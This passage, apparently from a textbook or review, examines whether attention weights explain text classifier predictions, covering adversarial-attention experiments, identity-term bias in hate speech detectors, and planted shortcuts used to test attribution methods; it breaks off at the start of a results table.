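They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. In every collection, the divergence came close to this maximum for many texts.

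In one negative film review, the original weight was mostly on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the classification. With the weight moved to "was", the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace conclude that a heatmap that highlights "waste" should not be taken to show that the model made its prediction because of that word.

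The hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights there often changed the prediction considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records indicate diabetes almost with certainty, so the prediction changes when attention moves away from them.

A change in probability can also understate the effect of the weights. If z falls from 6 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.993, which is within the permitted 0.01. A very confident classifier can therefore appear not to depend on its attention weights even when they noticeably affect z.

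### When shuffling costs nothing

This example shows why shuffling the attention weights changes some predictions but not others. Suppose three words have attention weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. As before, u is the evidence for "sarcastic" that each position supplies, and the constant b is zero.

If the LSTM has spread the same evidence over all positions, u might be 1.0, 0.95 and 1.05. Then z is 0.995, and the probability of "sarcastic" is 0.730. Across all six ways of assigning the weights to the words, z stays between 0.963 and 1.038 and the probability between 0.724 and 0.738. No shuffle changes the probability by more than Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01.

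Suppose that only the first word carries evidence, with u = 1.25, 0 and 0. The heatmap is the same and the probability is almost the same, at 0.731. But if the first word's weight drops to 0.15, z falls to 0.19 and the probability to 0.55. If the weight drops to 0.05, z falls to 0.06 and the probability to 0.52.

In general, moving a share δ of the total weight from some words to others changes z by at most

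δ (u_max − u_min)

where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest evidence values in the text. If all positions supply nearly the same evidence, no rearrangement of the weights can matter much.

The evidence at all three positions may have come from one word, so nearly equal evidence doesn't mean that the words are equally important. Suppose the first word is "plane", and the LSTM has passed the word's association with sarcasm on to the other two vectors. Moving the attention weight away from "plane" then changes almost nothing, but deleting the word from the text could change all three values of u. In the same way, the film review experiment shows that the prediction didn't depend on the weight at the position of "waste", but the prediction might still have changed if the word had been deleted.

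### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights at least identify the vectors that matter to the attention layer. They didn't delete words from the text. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the remaining ones to sum to 1, and ran only the output layer again. In the notation used here, removing item *k* changes the output by

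αₖ (z − uₖ) / (1 − αₖ)

Removing an item with a large weight therefore changes z little if the item's evidence is close to the average. In the example with spread evidence, removing the first word lowers z only from 0.995 to 0.975. When one word provides all the evidence, removing it lowers z from 1 to 0.

Serrano and Smith trained classifiers on questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted by topic, and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, sorted by rating. In some models the final attention layer weights sentences, and in others it weights all the words of a document at once. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always had a larger effect than removing a random item, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the two items' weights differed by 0.4. In the models that weight sentences and use a recurrent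 network, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted label in only about 9% to 14% of documents, although most documents had ten sentences or fewer.

They next removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the label changed. They compared this order with a random order and with a gradient order, which ranks items by how strongly the decision responds to a change in their weights. For every model with an encoder (a recurrent or convolutional network before the attention layer), the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many documents as it needed more. In several models that attend to individual words, they often had to remove nearly all the words.

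Comparing encoders supports the explanation that evidence is spread across positions. Labels changed after far fewer removals with a convolutional encoder, which combines each word with only its two neighbours on either side, than with a recurrent network that covers the whole text. Without an encoder, labels changed even sooner, and ranking items by attention weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent networks spread the signal from a few words across many positions. Attention is therefore a better guide to individual words in simple models, but these models can't detect a clash.

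### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the network that computes them. The layers learn together, and no trained model had produced the adversarial weights. The search for those weights also had a great deal of freedom, because a binary classifier condenses its input into one number. For an average IMDB review of 179 words, the search could vary 178 weights independently and had to preserve only one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people use attention as one possible explanation, so finding another doesn't make the first one false.

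*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) repeats the objection that altering the weights puts a model in a state that training would never have produced. This is a good reason not to treat the adversarial weights and the original ones as equally good explanations. The objection doesn't affect the narrower finding that, for many texts, the output hardly depended on how the weights were distributed.

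Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments on the binary tasks, except the one using tweets, many of which were no longer available. They first retrained the LSTM with all attention weights fixed at the same value. This lowered the F-scores only slightly on the two news collections, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They argue that these collections can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions, because there is no reason to expect it to do so when the model doesn't need attention. They therefore left both collections out of the remaining experiments.

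They next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On the short film review sentences, the models had similar attention weights. On the hospital records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between models, which makes the very different weights Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. These records probably contain no word that proves the absence of diabetes. If all positions supply about the same evidence, training does little to favor any one of them.

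The third experiment used the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word without access to its neighbours. This model had to use those weights during both training and testing. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped.

The fourth experiment replaced the separate search for each text with an adversary trained on the whole collection. For each text, training minimized

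TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α)

TVD is the difference between the predictions of the adversary and the original model, and KL measures how much their attention weights differ. A larger λ puts more weight on making the adversary's attention differ from the original model's. The table gives F-scores for the positive label, with λ set to 0.001 for the adversary.

| Model | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
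|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | All equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial LSTM | Pushed away from the original | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Learned by this model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
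| Word by word | From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself, so the LSTM's weights were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights worked poorly in the simple model on three of the four collections, and on SST and IMDB they did worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention learns something meaningful about the words in ordinary training, and that the adversary loses it.

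However, the adversarial LSTM classified IMDB reviews as well as the original did while attending to very different words. The average divergence between the two models' attention weights was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. The LSTM can presumably carry evidence from other words to the positions it attends to, which the word-by-word model can't do. The transfer experiment therefore tests whether the attended words are informative by themselves. In sarcasm detection, a politician's name that occurs mostly in sarcastic tweets would be informative in this sense, and attention to it would probably guide the word-by-word model well.

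The two pairs of researchers agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not the ground truth, that nobody knows how strong the correlations ought to be, and that a model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. They also acknowledge that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation experiments convincing. They confirm that trained adversaries exist for some tasks, and say this should concern anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction. In their view, whether attention is an explanation depends on whether explanations must be faithful or only plausible.

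### Weights from word counts

Wiegreffe and Pinter asked for tasks that need attention, and a related experiment may have used one. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) trained LSTMs to predict outcomes such as death within a year from hospital notes that were often thousands of words long. Adding attention raised the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by 0.08 to 0.13. They didn't test equal weights, so part of this gain may come from averaging over all the words instead of relying on the LSTM's last vectors.

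They then replaced the learned weights with weights based on each word's association with the label. To compute these, they fitted a logistic regression on word counts and applied a softmax to the absolute values of its coefficients. An LSTM trained with these fixed weights had an AUC between 0.01 lower and 0.03 higher than one that learned its own. Inserting the fixed weights into an already trained LSTM lowered the AUC by at most 0.05 and raised it on one task, although some losses were larger on a measure that is more sensitive to rare outcomes.

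Attention based only on label-correlated words can thus work about as well as learned attention. But the two sets of weights often differed considerably, so the result doesn't show that the LSTMs had learned to attend to label-correlated words. The logistic regression also did about as well as the LSTMs with attention, which suggests that these tasks required little context. The results might be different for sarcasm that depends on a clash.

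### Weights that carry the label

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that the choice of which words to highlight can itself indicate the label, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. The usual reading of a heatmap is instead that attention selects words and the next layer classifies what they contain. In the paper's extreme example, the attention layer highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The next layer then only has to check which position is highlighted, whatever the words mean.

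To demonstrate this, they added the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review. The attention layer computed its weights from an encoding of the whole review, but could assign them only to the first five words and these four tokens. The added tokens contain no information about a review, so a layer that highlights informative words should ignore them. When the next layer summed the weighted vectors, the four tokens received 68.3% of the weight in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones. Equal weights would have given them 44%. In positive reviews nearly all of this weight was on "A", while in negative reviews it was on the other three.

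The attention layer evidently computed the sentiment from the whole review and encoded it in the choice of token. Bai and colleagues think that "A" came to mark positive reviews because its fixed embedding is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad". Replacing the sum with a more complex network reduced the four tokens' share to 17.0% in positive reviews, but it was still 85.2% in negative ones. All these figures are for the training reviews, because the aim was to show how the models fit their data.

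This is the reverse of the case where the evidence is spread out. Moving the weight from "A" to "B" would probably change the prediction, so the model would pass a shuffling test even though "A" doesn't describe the film. The effect may also have influenced Wiegreffe and Pinter's transfer experiment, though they didn't test for this. Their LSTM computed its weights from the whole text, so the weights could have passed some of its conclusions on to the word-by-word model, as well as showing which words were informative.

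Bai and colleagues' simpler remedy is to train the later layers with random attention weights, freeze those layers, and only then train the attention layer. The later layers can't learn a code from random weights. In the version with the sum, the share of the four tokens fell to 6.9% in positive reviews and 20.6% in negative ones. The other remedy gives more importance in training to texts whose label is hard to guess from their attention weights. With the more complex network, this raised the share in positive reviews from 17.0% to 20.5%. The share in negative reviews was almost the same, at 20.8%, so the total no longer indicated the label.

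### Later evidence

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found more support for using attention weights as explanations. They grouped vectors by the rank of their weight within each text and estimated how much information each group contained about the model's output. For bidirectional LSTMs with the type of attention that Jain and Wallace mainly used, groups with higher weights consistently tended to contain more information, though the order became unreliable when the weights were close together. These results are averaged over many texts and apply to vectors rather than words.

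Most recent work concerns transformers. *Contribution Weights* (2026) measures a token's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the relative length of its value vector, and how closely that vector aligns with the layer's output. This resembles the product of αᵢ and w·hᵢ in attention pooling. The first token of a text often receives a lot of attention but contributes very little by this measure. In tests that intervened in the model, the measure identified critical tokens better than attention weights did.

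A position can also matter even when it receives little attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a model trained on a number theory problem. The position with the largest causal effect received almost no attention, and one of the two most attended positions wasn't among the ten with the largest effects.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax while language models were running. This raised the average weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a small Llama model did not predict any better, and results for two other models were mixed or slightly worse. But the weights were tiny to begin with, rising for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and Dangal and Shakya checked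 the increase only over short distances. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about much larger models.

### What readers make of the highlights

Other studies test whether the highlights help human readers. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by type of study, with help from a transformer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave the model's predicted probability an average rating above 4. They rated the attention highlights much lower. For systematic reviews, for example, the rating was 2.58 when background colour showed the weights and 1.75 when bars under the words did. The way the weights were drawn affected the ratings, which don't measure how the model worked. The highlights also showed only the last layer's weights, averaged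 over all its heads.

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) divided 180 people into nine groups and tested how well they could predict when an image classifier would be right. Groups that saw highlighted image regions did no better than the group without explanations, while some other kinds of explanation helped, including descriptions of what would have changed the classifier's answer. Despite the paper's title, the highlights came from attribution methods such as LIME, not attention weights. The results suggest that highlighting may be an unhelpful format even if the highlights are accurate, but the study didn't test the attention weights of text classifiers.

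### The plane exchange again

The two heatmaps of the exchange about the plane can mislead in opposite directions. The first classifier might put 0.70 of its weight on "plane" even though its LSTM has detected the clash between "fire" and "great" and passed the result to every position. Or its attention layer might use "plane" as a signal for "sarcastic", as Bai and colleagues' models used "A". In either case, the heatmap would look like evidence of a shortcut, but the label would stay the same if the writer had been on a train.

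The second classifier puts its attention weight on "fire" and "great", but its LSTM may have learned that messages about planes tend to be sarcastic and spread this evidence over the whole text. The heatmap would then suggest that the classifier understands the message, even though replacing "plane" with "train" changes the label. Where the evidence is evenly spread, shuffling the weights has little effect on either classifier, so we can't use shuffling to tell them apart.

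A high attention weight on a topic word is still a good reason to suspect a shortcut, since Serrano and Smith found that the most attended item usually matters more than a random one. To confirm this, a researcher has to change the word in the text and rerun the whole classifier, including the encoder.

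## Identity terms in hate speech detection

A hate speech classifier may flag the sentence "As a Muslim woman, I agree". *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to illustrate a well-known fault. Nothing in the sentence is hostile, so only "Muslim" and "woman" can explain the label. These are identity terms, words that refer to groups by features such as religion, gender or origin. They are topic words because they show whom a text is about but not whether the writer is hostile.

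Hate speech is rare, so researchers often collect examples by searching for keywords or sampling from sites where it is common. Attanasio and colleagues measured how closely the topics of three training collections matched the search keywords, on a scale from 0 to 1. They regard any score above 0.7 as strong selection bias, and all three collections scored above 0.85.

Identity terms can become associated with hate even when posts aren't collected by keyword search. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin et al., 2020) used a random sample of posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. In a simple word-count model, "muslim", "black" and "homosexual" were still among the strongest predictors of hate, presumably because people who attack a group usually name it. In HateXplain, another common dataset, 85% of the sentences with neutral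 names for marginalised groups are labelled "hate speech", according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025).

### Template tests

To test whether a prediction depends on an identity term, researchers write sentence frames such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___", insert every term into every frame, and run the classifier on the results. Each term then occurs equally often in hateful and harmless sentences, so the correct label doesn't depend on the term. To test misogyny detection in English, Attanasio and colleagues used 1,464 sentences with 12 words for women, such as "girl" and "wife". A more general test has 77,000 sentences with 50 terms.

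They used three versions of AUC to evaluate how well the scores rank hateful sentences above harmless ones:

- Subgroup AUC compares hateful and harmless sentences that contain the same term.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless sentences that contain the term with hateful sentences that don't. It is low if the term makes harmless sentences look hateful.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares hateful sentences that contain the term with harmless sentences that don't. It is low if the term makes hateful sentences look harmless.

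Suppose a classifier adds two points for a hostile frame and three points for "Muslims". "I hate all Muslims" scores 5 and "I love all Muslims" scores 3, so the subgroup AUC is 100%. But the friendly sentence outranks hateful sentences about every other group, which score 2, so the BPSN AUC is zero. Subgroup AUC measures only whether the classifier can tell the frames apart, so adding a constant number of points for the term itself doesn't change it.

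The misogyny test also can't detect a bias that is equally strong for all 12 words for women. Every sentence contains one of these words, so a classifier that added the same number of points for each would get the same AUCs as one that added none. The BPSN and BNSP averages are also identical to each other, because each comparison between a hateful sentence with one term and a harmless sentence with another counts once in both, so they can't show whether the classifier flags too much or too little. Measuring that requires the error rates at the classifier's decision threshold.

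### The attention entropy method

Attanasio and colleagues suspect that BERT overfits to a term when it builds the term's vector from too little context. If "girl" attends almost entirely to itself, its new vector contains little information about the rest of the sentence. Their method, entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR), measures this with the entropy of the token's own attention weights, which is low when the weights are concentrated. The entropy is computed from the attention the token gives, whereas a heatmap usually shows the attention it receives.

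For each layer, the method first averages the weights that token *i* assigns to token *j* over the 12 heads, giving a′ᵢⱼ. It then applies a softmax to these averages and calculates the entropy of the result:

aᵢⱼ = exp(a′ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a′ᵢₖ)

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

The average of Hᵢ over all tokens is the layer's entropy, H^ℓ. Training then minimises

L = L_C − α Σ_ℓ H^ℓ

where L_C is the usual classification loss and α is 0.01. Spreading attention more evenly lowers the total loss. The penalty applies to every token, so nobody has to list the identity terms in advance, which is the method's main attraction.

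Averaging over heads can hide narrow attention. If four heads each put all their weight on a different one of four tokens, every head has an entropy of zero, but their average is spread evenly across the tokens and has the maximum entropy.

### The effect of the second softmax

Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so their average is already a probability distribution. *Weigh Your Own Words* (Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2023) describes the extra softmax applied to this average as restoring a probability distribution, but it mainly flattens the weights.

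If a token's averaged weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their entropy is about 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The second softmax turns these weights into 0.378, 0.207, 0.207 and 0.207, which raises the entropy to about 1.35. The maximum for four tokens is 1.39, so a clearly concentrated distribution now looks almost even. If one token had all the weight, the entropy after the second softmax would still be 1.27 instead of zero.

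The compression is stronger in longer texts. With 20 tokens, the entropy after the second softmax can only vary between 2.953 and 2.996. Across 12 layers and with α at 0.01, moving from the most concentrated attention to perfectly even attention would lower the loss by about 0.005, compared with 0.36 without the second softmax. For comparison, a classifier that gives both labels a probability of 50% has a classification loss of 0.69. The penalty as published is therefore very weak, although it could still influence training once the classification loss is close to zero.

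### What improved

The table compares BERT's scores, in percent, with and without the penalty. MLMA is a collection of tweets about many different groups, and 88% of the tweets are hateful. The weighted F-score is the average of the F-scores for the two labels, weighted by label frequency.

| Collection | Model | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | Templates, weighted F | Templates, F for hateful | Test tweets, weighted F |
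|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | BERT | 70.97 | 66.62 | 58.19 | 64.61 | 69.60 |
| Misogyny, English | BERT with EAR | 80.08 | 75.18 | 62.59 | 70.58 | 70.90 |
| Misogyny, Italian | BERT | 47.30 | 47.54 | 39.72 | 61.17 | 81.57 |
| Misogyny, Italian | BERT with EAR | 48.59 | 48.65 | 40.64 | 62.71 | 83.29 |
| MLMA | BERT | 69.38 | 67.12 | 50.24 | 39.65 | 64.70 |
| MLMA | BERT with EAR | 74.31 | 71.25 | 40.09 | 67.45 | 83.05 |

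On the English misogyny data, the penalty raised subgroup AUC by nine points, meaning the model was better at separating hateful template sentences from harmless ones, while the F-score on real tweets stayed about level. Because half the template sentences are hateful, the error rates can be calculated from the two template F-scores. These imply that plain BERT recognised about 75% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. With the penalty, the rates were about 86% and 57%. These figures are approximate because the F-scores are averages over ten training runs. The improvement on the templates came from catching more hateful sentences, and harmless sentences about women were still wrongly flagged about as often.

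In Italian, the bias scores barely changed. Both models scored slightly below the 50% expected from random scores, so neither could separate hateful templates from harmless ones, even though both did well on real tweets.

The MLMA result looks worse at the decision threshold than its AUC suggests. The model with the penalty had F-scores of 40.09 and 67.45, not far from the 33.33 and 66.66 it would get by labelling every template sentence hateful. Its scores imply that it flagged roughly nine in ten harmless sentences, compared with about a quarter for plain BERT. As trained, it would make the original problem worse, though a different threshold might make better use of the improved ranking.

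Attanasio and colleagues also show seven English tweets that their model labelled correctly, five of which plain BERT had mistaken for misogyny. One is from a victim of abuse, and several use slurs without misogyny. These real tweets suggest some benefit that the templates don't capture, but a few selected successes don't show how common it is.

### Did low entropy cause the bias?

The method also produces a list of suspect terms. Attanasio and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuned BERT models on their training texts, averaged each term's entropy over all its occurrences, and listed the ten terms with the lowest averages in each collection. Most are slurs, insults or sexual words, but the lists also include "shut", "trying" and "okay". Several of the listed terms occur almost only in hateful texts, and the researchers suggest that BERT uses a narrower context for a word the more its occurrences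 are concentrated in one class.

Only one of the 30 tested identity terms, "girls", appears in these lists. If low entropy explained the bias on the template tests, the tested terms should be near the top.

The second softmax also makes the lists hard to interpret. The highest possible entropy in a text of 10 tokens is 2.303, when attention is perfectly even. The lowest possible entropy in a text of 11 tokens is 2.329, when all the attention is on one token. For any two lengths, every token in the longer text has a higher entropy than every token in the shorter one, whatever the model attends to. A term's average under the published formula therefore depends mostly on the length of the texts it appears in. "Shut" may be on two of the lists because people write it in short, abusive tweets. Leaving out the second softmax and dividing each entropy by the maximum for its text would give a fairer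 ranking.

The improvement in English is also inconclusive. Part of it may come from longer training, particularly since the penalty is so weak. Attanasio and colleagues trained the EAR models for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), a number they chose by grid search together with α, while their general setup stopped training once the loss on held-out data had not improved for five epochs. Training plain BERT for the same 20 epochs would have tested whether longer training contributed. Testing a penalty unrelated to attention would have shown whether other kinds of regularisation also help, and comparing the change in each term's entropy with the change in its AUC would have tested the proposed cause more directly.

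Bonaldi and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later called it a "strong assumption" that evenly spread attention prevents overfitting to specific words. They trained GPT-2 to write replies to hate speech and found a correlation of 0.42 between the entropy of a reply's attention and human ratings of its specificity. This may be because longer replies are more specific and also have higher entropy. They also tried the opposite approach, a penalty that directs a fixed share of attention towards identity terms and words from common stereotypes, because a good reply has to address them.

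### Penalising listed words

Kennedy and colleagues had penalised a word's effect on the output instead of its attention. Their method estimates that effect by sampling and occlusion (SOC). It replaces the words around "muslim", for example, with alternatives sampled from a language model, and measures how much the classifier's score changes when it masks "muslim". The importance φ is the average change over many such contexts:

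φ(p) = E[s(x) − s(x without p)]

Here s is the difference between the scores for "hate" and "non-hate". Training adds α Σ φ(w)² to the loss, where the sum runs over a list of words. Because the surrounding words vary, the penalty mostly reduces what a word contributes by itself. The classifier can still learn that "muslim" signals hate in combination with particular words.

The list for Gab contained 25 words taken from the strongest features of the word-count model. The list for Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, contained ten of them. To measure false positives, the researchers collected *New York Times* articles containing the listed words (12,500 for the Gab list and 5,000 for the Stormfront list) and assumed that none were hate speech. The table shows averages over ten runs, in percent.

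| Model | Gab, recall | Gab, F-score | News accuracy after Gab | Stormfront, F-score | News accuracy after Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Listed words deleted | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

After training on Gab, plain BERT flagged about 22% of the news articles. The stronger penalty reduced this to about 10%. Deleting the listed words from all the texts reduced it almost as much, but the classifier then missed more hate speech. This is good evidence that the prediction depended on the words, and that a classifier needs them in some contexts. The news articles alone could not have shown that the words are needed, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 100% on them.

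The penalty also changed which words the classifier relied on most. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places in the ranking of average importance, while "poisoned", "rotting" and "infection" rose, as they should if the model had learned to recognise dehumanising language. But "stayed", "alive" and "ought" also entered the top 20, with "stayed" rising by 5,606 places. These words have little to do with hate speech, so the model may have replaced some of its old shortcuts with new ones.

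The list is the method's main weakness. Kennedy and colleagues used the words they had penalised to select the news articles for their test, so the test does not cover groups they left out. When Attanasio and colleagues applied the method to the English misogyny data, its subgroup AUC was 78.11. Without "woman" and "women" on the list, the AUC fell to 68.58, below that of plain BERT. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of removing the two words, because the method trained poorly on this collection even with the full list and its results varied widely between runs. Its weighted F-score on the test tweets was only 57.4 with the full list.

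### Moving attention to the right words

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one of BERT's attention heads to attend to the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for a label. On HateXplain, a measure of overlap with the annotators' choices rose from 0.130 for plain BERT to 0.539.

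The bias scores were mixed. BNSP AUC rose from 0.757 to 0.835 and BPSN AUC from 0.709 to 0.718, but subgroup AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.714, meaning the classifier became worse at separating toxic from normal posts about the same group. Deleting the most attended words changed its predictions slightly less than it changed plain BERT's. The training therefore made the attention weights far more plausible but, by this measure, no more faithful, perhaps because the other 143 heads could continue as before.

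### Current moderation systems

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They replaced the name of a marginalised group in a sentence with that of a dominant one and compared the two scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average. The effects were small for women and Black people and mostly absent for Latinx and Asian people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

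Swapping identity terms in a text can separate the effect of the term from that of the words around it. Google's service wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims, but swapping the identity terms had little effect on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" contributed to the errors, though they say this needs more research. They also read a sample of 928 false positives from all five services. Some were neutral sentences in which only the identity term seemed to trigger the label. The share of such sentences ranged from 6% for Perspective, developed by Google's sister company Jigsaw, to 27% for Microsoft's service.

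General language models prompted to classify text seem to handle plain mentions of groups better. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8% of neutral and 15% of positive statements about groups in HateCheck, a suite of template tests. It also wrongly flagged 94% of statements that quote hate speech to condemn it and 71% of those in which members of a group use a reclaimed slur, cases that a model cannot recognise just by ignoring a group's name.

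The reliability of newer models still varies by group. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human ones on machine-written texts about 34 groups. The F-score for hate was 0.96 for texts about Christians but about 0.76 for texts about Black or Asian people. The model labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. But the texts about each group were different, so the gap may come from their wording rather than the group names.

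Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by using 421 HateCheck templates that are worded identically for seven groups. In September 2026 they tested four current language models, each of which had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two labels) above 95% on the whole suite. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared when they compared identical sentences. The apparent differences had come mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

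The group's name still affected whether the models recognised hate. Two of them, Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash, missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. For example, Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", but it flagged the same sentence about every other group. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 made this kind of error, it explained the statement about women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, while citing protected status for at least one other group. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Wang and Song treat them only as the model's stated criteria. HateCheck's definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt did not close the gap. It also led one model to miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition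 does not mention.

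## Actor names planted in film reviews

Swapping a word and rerunning the classifier shows whether a prediction depends on that word, but someone has to suspect the word first. Attribution methods score every word at once, so they could identify words to test, but they often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to one BERT classifier and one film review containing the word "eastwood". One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth scored it in between. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on particular names could not tell from these scores which method is right.

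Researchers can check the methods by planting a shortcut. They add a feature to the training texts, tie it to a label and train a classifier on those texts. If they can show that the classifier uses the feature, they know a faithful method should highlight it.

### Attention to planted articles

A planted feature gives a known answer only if the classifier uses it, and a classifier could ignore a marker word in positive reviews and judge them by the rest of the text. To rule this out, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. Nothing else in the reviews predicts the label, so a classifier that does much better than chance on new reviews must be using the articles.

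An LSTM with attention pooling reached more than 97% accuracy on these reviews. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight. Over eleven training runs, their share of the weight averaged 10.3%. A heatmap would therefore barely highlight the articles, even though they are the only words that matter.

In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. Those in the first half were all changed to one randomly chosen article. On average, the informative articles received 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones about 12.6%, judging by the reported figures. The shares varied widely between runs.

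Zhou and colleagues conclude that these attention weights can hardly serve as attributions. The LSTM may well have carried information about the articles to neighbouring positions, in which case the attention layer was using that information after all. But that doesn't help a reader who wants to know which words to fix. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of any diagnostic tool on a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature before using the tool on a real model.

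### Testing attribution methods

Bastings and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol for text classifiers. They left the original training texts and labels in place and added synthetic examples, which made the training set 20% larger. Each synthetic example was a copy of a real text with special tokens inserted at random positions and a label determined by those tokens. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

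- With a single token, its presence alone determines the label.
- With a token in context, it determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, the same two tokens indicate one label in one order and the other label in the reverse order.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that neither token was informative alone.

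Two checks confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. The BERT and LSTM models scored at least 99.7% on test texts that all contained a planted shortcut. Models of the same design trained only on the original data scored 50% on these texts, so the rest of the text could not have indicated the label.

They then tested four kinds of attribution method. Two of them use the gradient, which is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each number in a word's embedding. The gradient norm is the length of that vector, and gradient times input is that vector's dot product with the embedding.

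Integrated gradients addresses a weakness of both. When a model is already very confident, its output can be almost flat, so the derivatives are close to zero even for decisive words. The method therefore averages the derivatives at *m* points on the way from an uninformative baseline *b*, such as a text of mask tokens, to the real text *x*:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f(b + (k/m)(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ

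LIME scores each word without using derivatives. It masks random subsets of the words, runs the classifier on each masked copy and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked among the top tokens in IMDB film reviews. For a two-token shortcut, "top" means the two highest-scoring tokens.

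| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
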